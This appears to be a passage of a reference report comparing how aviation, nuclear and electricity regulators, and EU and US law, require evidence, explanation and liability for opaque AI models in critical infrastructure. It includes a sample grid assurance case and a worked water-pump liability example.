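The evidence EASA requires from a developer depends on what a failure could do as well as on the level. The agency told Halldale that it would limit the criticality of AI systems at first and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers must instead train a new version offline and introduce it through a documented change process. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an account on a website about drone rules, adds that the proposal excludes any system whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA has thus postponed the hardest cases, including systems limited to one failure in a billion hours, a target that no feasible test could confirm.

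### Assurance of the learning process

Aircraft engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down one side from requirements to code and back up the other through tests. EASA's version is a W, with extra steps for collecting data, training the model and checking what it has learned. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency described the aim of this "learning assurance" as opening the black box "as much as practicable".

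The evidence has to begin with the data because the code no longer follows directly from the requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists what EASA then asks for in its guidance: a numerical bound on how much worse the model could perform on new data, tests against a formal specification, and evidence that the model's behaviour is stable across all the conditions in which it will operate. EASA calls those conditions the operational design domain, which is close to what this reference calls the validity domain. Statistical tests alone cannot satisfy these objectives.

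EASA suggests finding gaps by dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each one, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). The toy network has two inputs, so ten slices of each make 100 boxes, and an engineer could easily fill them all with data. The models that predicted the frequency of Europe's grids had 66 inputs, so ten slices of each would make 10⁶⁶ boxes, and any dataset would leave nearly all of them empty.

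Most of those boxes describe impossible conditions, such as full sunshine at midnight. The engineer can leave them out, but then has to justify where the possible conditions end. A regulator should look closely at that boundary, because a combination the engineer thinks is impossible may just not have happened yet.

### Explanations for users and for engineers

EASA's 2024 concept paper, on which the proposal builds, separates "operational" explainability, which is for the people who use the system, from explainability for engineers during development and investigators after an incident. The distinction is useful because a pilot with seconds to act can't use the same explanation as an investigator with months.

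EASA says the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context" rather than as high as possible. The experiments with air traffic controllers support this, since experienced controllers preferred to see a proposed solution without the reasons. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. Regulators should ask whether the person could realistically perform that role when things go wrong.

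Some opacity will remain even after a developer has done all this, and EASA's framework addresses it in a separate step called safety risk mitigation. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, a consultation on special conditions for such systems, describes this step as mitigating the residual risk of the "AI black box". The step would probably involve safeguards like the monitors and fallbacks already described.

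Pilots' associations want a stricter rule. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), it and the international pilots' federation also called for transparent and explainable systems. Taken literally, the statement to Halldale would exclude almost every large neural network, regardless of its performance or safeguards. The association argues more convincingly that equipment should not be held to a lower standard because it is called "AI".

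EASA is more lenient about tools. If someone independently and fully verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is aviation's formal approval for software used in engineering work. A grid operator could treat a neural network that drafts tomorrow's generator schedule the same way, provided the simulator that checks the schedule covers voltage as well as line loadings.

### Where the aviation rules stand

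The proposal is not yet final. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by early September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular fields, starting with airworthiness, drones and air traffic management. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so as of September.

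The technical standard that European and US industry committees are writing together for developers is also unfinished. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found it listed in October as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until the rules are ready, EASA issues special conditions for individual projects. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approvals to be for systems that warn pilots they may run off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

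The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a less detailed approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, setting out principles instead of numbered objectives. It separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation. The FAA proposes to start with lower-risk uses and build on experience. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility for safety stays with the people who design and operate the aircraft.

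EASA and the FAA both prefer to start with fixed models in less critical roles. Their differences matter most to a developer preparing an application. EASA's drafts provide a long list of objectives to work through, while an FAA applicant has to settle more of the evidence with the agency during the project. The FAA's approach can adapt faster to new technology, but other companies and the public learn less about what evidence the agency considers sufficient.

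### Nuclear regulators look at the whole system

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper advises developers to consider how much autonomy the AI has and how serious a failure would be, and to keep using established safety engineering, but it sets no requirements. A tool that searches maintenance records needs much less scrutiny than one that adjusts a reactor, even if both contain the same kind of neural network.

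Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) already expects two separate lines of evidence for software whose reliability is hard to measure. "Production excellence" means that the developers followed good practice throughout, and "independent confidence-building" means that other people examined and tested the finished product. The first line of evidence is weaker for a neural network, because developers have little agreed good practice to follow. Independent tests cannot easily make up for that when the reliability target is very high.

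Before the joint paper, ONR and the Environment Agency tried out this kind of reasoning in a "sandbox", where specialists and regulators discussed two imagined applications, one to help assess the condition of plant structures and one to guide robots in confined spaces. The trial let the regulators see what a safety argument might look like without approving anything.

In October 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a review of gaps in its rules and guides. Some guides assume that a person performs a task, so they can't be used to judge an AI system that performs it instead. None of the three regulators had licensed a neural network to protect a reactor when the joint paper appeared. The document-search tool at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is a poor precedent for such a licence.

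### Electricity regulators ask for less

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the large grids of the US and much of Canada. In November 2024 it published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations. The paper discusses uses such as forecasting and decision support, and risks such as poor data and staff relying too much on AI output. It favours keeping people responsible for decisions.

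NERC's binding standards mostly specify what operators must achieve. For example, a transmission operator must ensure that the state of its grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes. The definition of this assessment lists factors it must consider, such as demand, generation and equipment out of service, but does not prescribe a type of model. An auditor can therefore confirm that the assessment took place without asking whether anyone can explain it.

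In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. Ofgem asks energy companies to manage AI in proportion to its risk, with attention to safety, security, fairness and sustainability. It also encourages transparency, but the guidance creates no new licence conditions, so a company that ignored it would face enforcement action only if it also broke an existing rule.

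New York's Public Service Commission has started by finding out what AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026, it ordered them to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. The order covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes it as one of the first such requirements in the country. Commission chairman Rory Christian said AI had already brought some benefits to New Yorkers but that new tools carry risks. Officials were particularly concerned about privacy and models that make things up.

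Utilities must state how they use each system and what kind of model it is, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The Commission won't learn much about opacity from this category, because a three-question decision tree and a neural network with 138 million weights could both count as classical machine learning. A more useful report would also state whether the system's output acts on equipment directly, who can explain that output, and what takes over if the utility turns the system off. But even a basic inventory is an improvement, because the Commission cannot inspect systems it doesn't know about.

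### The regulators compared

| Body | Is an explanation required? | Who should receive it? | What may compensate for a missing explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Yes, of the design, but not of each output | The safety assessor | Other evidence the assessor accepts; a separate conventional safety system |
| EASA (proposed) | Yes, fitted to the context | Users, engineers and investigators | Safeguards against the remaining risk; for tools, full independent checks of the output |
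| FAA (2024 roadmap) | No general requirement | Agreed for each project | Evidence of safety in proportion to the risk |
| Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (joint paper) | No fixed requirement, but developers must justify the system's safety | The regulator | Established safety engineering around the AI |
| NERC | No | Nobody in particular | Operators must meet the reliability standards whatever model they use |
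| Ofgem | Encouraged, not required | Depends on the use | Risk management in proportion to the use |
| New York Public Service Commission | No, only a description of the AI and its use | The Commission | Not applicable, since a report is not an approval |

The gap between the evidence required in aviation and in electricity is larger than the difference in danger can justify, since a blackout can kill people too. The gap is partly historical. Aviation authorities approve a design before anyone may fly it, so they have to decide in advance what evidence is enough. Electricity regulators mostly set duties for operators and investigate breaches. An electricity company can therefore put a model into its control room without anyone outside the company examining the case for it.

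### A sample assurance case

Such a company could write an assurance case anyway. Suppose a transmission operator wants a neural network to recommend how to relieve lines that are about to overload. The network suggests a change, such as switching a connection in a substation. A conventional simulator checks whether every line would stay within its limit after the change, even if any one component then failed. Staff see only the suggestions that pass and decide whether to use them.

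The operator's main claim is that using the model will not make overloads or blackouts more likely than its present procedure does. The claim applies to this grid only, and to decisions that leave at least 30 minutes to act. It depends on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence offered | Where a regulator could reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the model only within its validity domain | Software hides suggestions when demand, weather or grid layout is outside the tested range | The software checks each quantity separately and misses untested combinations |
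| The simulator stops harmful suggestions | It caught 999 of 1,000 harmful suggestions in a test | The simulator and the network rely on the same data |
| Staff can manage without the model | Crews relieved overloads without it in simulator sessions | The crews learned the job before the model arrived, and new recruits may not have their skills |
| A new version cannot enter service untested | The operator keeps a fixed copy and repeats all tests before a change | The contract lets the vendor withdraw the old version at short notice |
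| The operator will notice if performance declines | Monthly counts of rejected suggestions and overloads | Nobody records better options that the model failed to suggest |

The case does not explain why the network suggests one change rather than another. It also does not rely on staff to spot harmful suggestions, because the operator has not measured how often they would.

A regulator could reject the operator's main claim, that it will do no worse than its present procedure, before reaching the table. If the operator has never counted how often that procedure leads to harmful switching, it has no basis for the comparison. Many operators would probably have to spend a year measuring their staff's decisions before they could judge the model's.

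The second claim is technically the most important. Suppose the network makes 20 suggestions a day, or 7,300 a year, and 1 in 200 would be harmful. If the simulator misses 1 in 1,000 of those, a harmful suggestion reaches the screen about once in 27 years. But the network and the simulator rely on the same record of which switches are open. If errors in that record cause 2% of the harmful suggestions, and the simulator misses all of these, one will reach the screen about every 16 months. A regulator should not accept the 27-year figure unless the operator has a separate source for the switch positions, such as a direct reading from the substation.

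The validity domain also matters because serious overloads may occur mostly outside it. Suppose the grid was inside the domain for 8,500 of last year's 8,760 hours, or 97% of the time, but 9 of the year's 12 serious overloads occurred in the other 260 hours. Staff would have had no help from the model in three-quarters of the cases for which the operator bought it. This wouldn't make the model dangerous, but it would make the third claim, that staff can manage without it, much more important than its place in the table suggests.

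Finally, a regulator should consider the claims together. If each of the five has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An operator that finds this too low could strengthen the weakest claims or ask to use the model more narrowly at first. For example, it could spend six months using the model only for next-day plans, so that staff have hours to check each suggestion.

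## What does the law require, and who is liable when a decision cannot be explained?

Neither the EU nor the US has a general law against running infrastructure with a model that nobody can explain. The EU has detailed rules for some safety-related AI, but they will not apply until December 2027. The US leaves most regulation to sector regulators and voluntary guidance. People can already sue over damage in both places, but they usually have to show what went wrong, which is hard when even the vendor's engineers cannot tell.

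### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk in the EU?

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes strict duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Aircraft and trains come under their own safety laws, which are due to include similar requirements.

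Much therefore depends on how the Act defines "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, redefined the term in July 2026. An AI system now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for the non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or automation does not qualify.

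The European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May. They are not binding, but regulators will probably use the final version as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The draft also requires the operator to be a "critical entity", a company designated by its government under a separate EU directive. As McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains, the same AI system falls outside point 2 if an undesignated company uses it. A small waterworks could therefore avoid duties that a large one would have for an identical pump controller.

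The table shows some of the draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Spotting anomalies on a power grid to support decisions about stability or shutdowns | Yes | It concerns critical functions of the grid |
| Spotting anomalies on a power grid for staff to check | No | It only gives staff more information |
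| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and staff decide what to do |
| Forecasting grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |
| Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |

The two examples about spotting anomalies are almost the same. Without changing the formula or the lamp in the control room, a vendor could describe the toy network as supporting decisions about grid stability, which would probably make it high-risk, or as giving a warning for staff to check, which probably would not.

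The amendment makes it harder to avoid the duties through careful wording, because a system also counts as high-risk if its failure would endanger people. But the Commission's draft guidelines predate the amendment, and they exclude imbalance forecasts even though the Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability. Elia's tool in Belgium makes this kind of forecast. In the final guidelines, the Commission needs to settle whether a forecast can endanger people when other equipment or staff come between the forecast and the harm. If it keeps its present answer, the high-risk duties will miss most of the forecasting and advisory tools that grid operators have put into service.

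### What vendors and operators must do

The Act calls the company that puts an AI system on the market the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". In infrastructure, these are usually the vendor and the operator. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the vendor's current duties.

A vendor must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the operator to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The Act also requires them to describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so it does not require a reason for every output. The instructions for the toy network might state three facts that are more useful to an operator than most attributions: the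 operator should act on a score of 1 or more, the vendor tested the system with wind at up to 70% of supply, and the system missed 3% of overloads in those tests.

The system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and resist errors and attacks, including adversarial examples. The Act does not set a number, so a vendor whose network misses 1 dangerous state in 100 can't tell whether that is good enough. The vendor has to look to technical standards, which are still overdue.

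To allow human oversight, the vendor must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, although the experiments with control-room staff give little reason to think awareness alone is enough. A stop button is less suitable for a power grid than for a pump, because a grid cannot be stopped safely. The Act allows for this by requiring such measures only "as appropriate and proportionate".

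The operator also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and monitor how the system performs. If the operator has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the vendor and the authorities.

High-risk systems must record events automatically, and vendors and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification, including the input data that produced a match, but has no such list for infrastructure. An operator might therefore keep a log of alarms for six months, believe it has complied, and still be unable to work out why an alarm sounded.

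After a serious incident, the operator must immediately inform the vendor and then the authorities. The vendor must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10, and most other serious incidents within 15. Before telling the authorities, the vendor must not change the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This rule is especially useful for neural networks, because retraining can destroy the only copy of the model that made the mistake.

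Vendors of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the EU AI Act currently involves outside assessors only for biometric systems. Authorities can investigate later and fine a company that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Why the right to an explanation leaves out infrastructure

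Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an operator uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which includes the 2026 amendment, still excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. Someone whose bank refuses a loan because of an AI credit score can therefore ask for an explanation, but a household that loses power because a high-risk AI system selected its district for disconnection has no such right under Article 86.

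The Act gives no reason for the exclusion, but some are plausible. The right suits decisions about a particular person, whereas a grid operator that disconnects 20,000 homes has usually made no judgement about any of the people in them. A detailed explanation could also show an attacker which lines or pumps matter most. The Act makes other exceptions for infrastructure. Operators do not have to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights, and vendors register them nationally instead of in the EU's database.

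An operator could explain a decision confidentially to its regulator, which weakens the security argument against disclosure. People also have a legitimate interest in how a model distributes hardship. If a model always disconnects the same poor district first, residents may want to know whether the cause is the grid's layout or a pattern the model learned from old records.

Even if Article 86 were extended, it would entitle people to know the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model computed its output. For power cuts, the operator could do more good by publishing the rules for choosing districts and letting a regulator check whether the model follows them.

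### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the amendment came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin (2026) reports. For AI built into certain regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by noting that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Starting on time would have raised costs. For example, a vendor that had guessed what "appropriate" accuracy meant might have had to retest its system once a standard appeared.

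More than 100 civil-society groups opposed the wider package of changes when the Commission proposed it in 2025, arguing that it weakened people's protections. For infrastructure, the strongest objection is about systems already in use. The Act exempts high-risk systems that enter service before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems lose this exemption in August 2030, but private operators' systems do not. The exemption also covers a whole model line, so a vendor that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years. OT lasts so long that a controller installed just before the deadline could still be running outside the rules in 2040.

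The exemption may also discourage useful updates. If a network's accuracy falls because the grid has changed, the vendor ought to retrain it. But if retraining counts as a significant change of design, the vendor will have to comply with every high-risk duty, so it may prefer not to retrain.

The argument for delay is convincing for accuracy requirements, because vendors cannot easily demonstrate accuracy without an agreed test. It is much less convincing for logs and incident reports, because an operator can start recording what its model did without a European standard.

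### The United States has little binding law

US infrastructure operators must follow their sector regulators' rules, which seldom mention AI. New York's reporting order is one exception. Most federal documents about AI in infrastructure are voluntary guidance.

In December 2025, agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published joint OT guidance that they state is voluntary. They warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies encourage operators to look for interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but call it "an open question" whether explanation techniques are adequate for OT. This is a fair assessment, given how often attributions disagree. Operators should therefore not treat a vendor's explanation screen as proof that they have followed the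 guidance.

NIST is still developing its profile for critical infrastructure. The concept note by Sheh and Stanley, dated 7 April 2026, describes a profile that would help operators turn their needs into requirements they can give to developers and suppliers. Its examples include monitoring systems that check whether conditions have left the "verified regions of validity" and robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers. NIST has asked for examples, common problems and gaps in existing guidance. The note contains no tests, thresholds or date for a draft.

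The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires an organisation that lets a "critical" AI system control all or part of an infrastructure facility to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider NIST's voluntary framework or another recognised one, so NIST's framework has some legal weight in Montana.

The duty is modest, since the organisation need not write the policy until after it deploys the system, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The act sets no penalty for failing to write one. It covers only AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which it does not define. It also exempts many systems that answer questions or make recommendations in ordinary language, which could include a chatbot that tells staff which valve to open.

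The original bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed that requirement, although it would have done more for safety than a written policy. An operator could meet it without understanding the model, and an inspector could test compliance in an afternoon.

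Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. If a language model's output causes an unsafe switching action and someone gets hurt, the injured person's lawyer will ask why the operator ignored a public warning from nine government agencies. The guidance makes it harder for the operator to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger, although it does not make the operator liable.

### How opacity gets in the way of proof

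Someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that opaque models undermine these tests because the tests were designed for people, whose reasons a court can examine.

With ordinary software, an expert might find that a programmer typed 390 cm instead of 290 cm as the level at which a pump should stop, and so identify the mistake, who made it and its effect. A neural network may contain no such mistake. Its developers can show that they used good data and a normal training method, and say they could not have predicted this particular output. That defence becomes more believable as the model becomes more opaque.

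Bathaee opposed making companies strictly liable for everything their AI does, because he thought this would discourage smaller developers. He also opposed a general transparency requirement. He proposed a sliding scale instead. Courts would apply the usual legal tests when people supervise a transparent model. As the model becomes more opaque or autonomous, they would relax those tests and pay more attention to how carefully people had tested, limited and monitored it.

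This approach suits infrastructure because those decisions leave evidence that a court can understand. A judge can ask why a tank had no independent shutdown without interpreting a model's two million weights. But supervision should reduce a defendant's liability only if it works. Otherwise, an operator could limit its liability by assigning someone to monitor output that she has no means of checking.

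Courts also have an older way to deal with missing explanations. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say how it had happened, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, and required the warehouse owner to prove otherwise.

### The EU's new product liability rules

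The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive helps people who cannot see inside the product in two ways. If they present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also presume part of the case:

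- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
- It can presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

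The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The last one is the most relevant to neural networks, and a claimant can rely on it without explaining how the AI works. But "likely" can still be hard to show. A defect is easy to infer when a controller overflows a tank on a calm night. If a model's forecast is one of a dozen things that went wrong before a blackout, the claimant may be unable to show that the forecast probably made the difference.

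A vendor can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it supplied the product. This defence should not succeed if an engineer could have found the failure by running the network on a realistic input, even if nobody could explain why the network failed.

The directive leaves out many of the people and organisations that an infrastructure failure would hurt. Only individuals can claim, so a water company cannot use it against its vendor. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used exclusively for work. A bakery that loses a day's sales in a blackout cannot claim for them. The right to claim usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, though the controller may still be in use then.

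Those left out have to rely on contracts or national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed another directive, on AI liability, that would have set rules on disclosure and presumptions for fault-based claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after lawmakers failed to agree.

Operators may also face product liability claims. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the French distribution company Enedis counted as a producer of electricity because it changed the voltage before delivery. The case concerned damage from a power surge and arose under the old directive. If a neural network controls the voltage and causes a surge, the distribution company may be liable for defective electricity even if it was not careless.

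### One failed pump decision

Suppose a water company installs a new pump controller in 2028. The vendor built it around a neural network from a separate model supplier. One night the network leaves the pump running and the tank overflows. The water causes €60,000 of damage to a house, €150,000 to a printing company's machines and €400,000 to the water company's own equipment.

The homeowner has the easiest claim. He can sue the vendor under the directive, and the model supplier too if the network was a defective component. A controller that floods a house on an ordinary night has obviously malfunctioned, so he probably does not need an explanation of its decision. He may also have a claim against the water company under national law. In Germany, for example, companies that pipe water are generally liable for damage from escaping water, even if they were not at fault.

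The directive does not help the printing company, because the company is a business and its machines were for work. It needs a claim under national law. The water company has to rely on its contract with the vendor, and whether its claim succeeds depends on what it can prove about the night of the flood.

When a court needs to establish what caused an accident, a neural network has one advantage over a human decision-maker, because engineers can replay its decision. Suppose the log shows that at 02:00 the gauge read 289 cm, the level was rising by 2 cm a minute, and version 4.2 of the network kept the pump running. An engineer can feed the same readings into version 4.2 and the version before it. If 4.1 stops the pump and 4.2 does not, she has strong evidence that the tank would not have overflowed without the update, even if she cannot explain the network's weights.

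| What the log and replay show | Cause | Contract term that matters |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge read 250 cm when the tank was at 289 cm, and the network stops the pump when given the true level | Faulty gauge | Who had to maintain and calibrate the gauge |
| Version 4.1 stops the pump and version 4.2 does not | The update | Who had to announce, test and approve updates |
| Both versions keep pumping, although conditions were within the validity domain | The original model | What accuracy the vendor promised |
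| Water was flowing in faster than in any test, and staff ignored a message to take over | Use outside the validity domain | Whether the instructions told staff to take over, and how quickly |
| The log contains only the command to keep pumping | Unknown | Who had to record the inputs and the model version |

The replay does not show whether anyone was careless, so the court would look at what people did before the flood. If the supplier released version 4.2 without running its usual tests, or the vendor installed it without telling the water company, that is a fault a judge can understand. The water company may share the blame if it relied on the network alone and had no separate shutdown.

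Even with clear proof, the water company may not recover all its money. If its contract with the vendor limits damages to one year's fee of €50,000, the company bears the other €350,000. The vendor cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the homeowner under the directive.

The vendor may then try to recover its losses from the model supplier. The amended AI Act requires a vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply with the high-risk duties, and authorities can fine those that don't. They do not have to agree on who pays for a flood. A supplier can avoid some duties to cooperate by stating clearly that customers must not turn its AI system into a high-risk one. A company that builds a pump controller from such a system anyway takes over the provider's duties and may get no help in meeting them.

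CISA and its partners suggest that an operator's contract require the vendor to disclose what AI its product contains, warn the operator if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator disable AI features. To cover the pump case, the contract should also require the vendor to announce every update in advance, keep the old versions, and help reconstruct any incident. The log should record the inputs, the output, the time, the model version and anything staff did in response.

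Six months is too short to keep these records, because an injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Storage limits don't justify such a short period. At a kilobyte per decision, a controller that makes one decision a minute would produce about 5 gigabytes of records in ten years, and a copy of a network with two million weights would add only about 8 megabytes.

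Decisions made by a language model rented over the internet are harder to replay, because the operator has no copy of the model and its answers can vary. The operator therefore has to log the full question, the model's settings, any documents the model looked up and its complete answer. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the version used available for testing. If the supplier refuses, the operator should know before signing that it may never be able to show what caused a bad decision.
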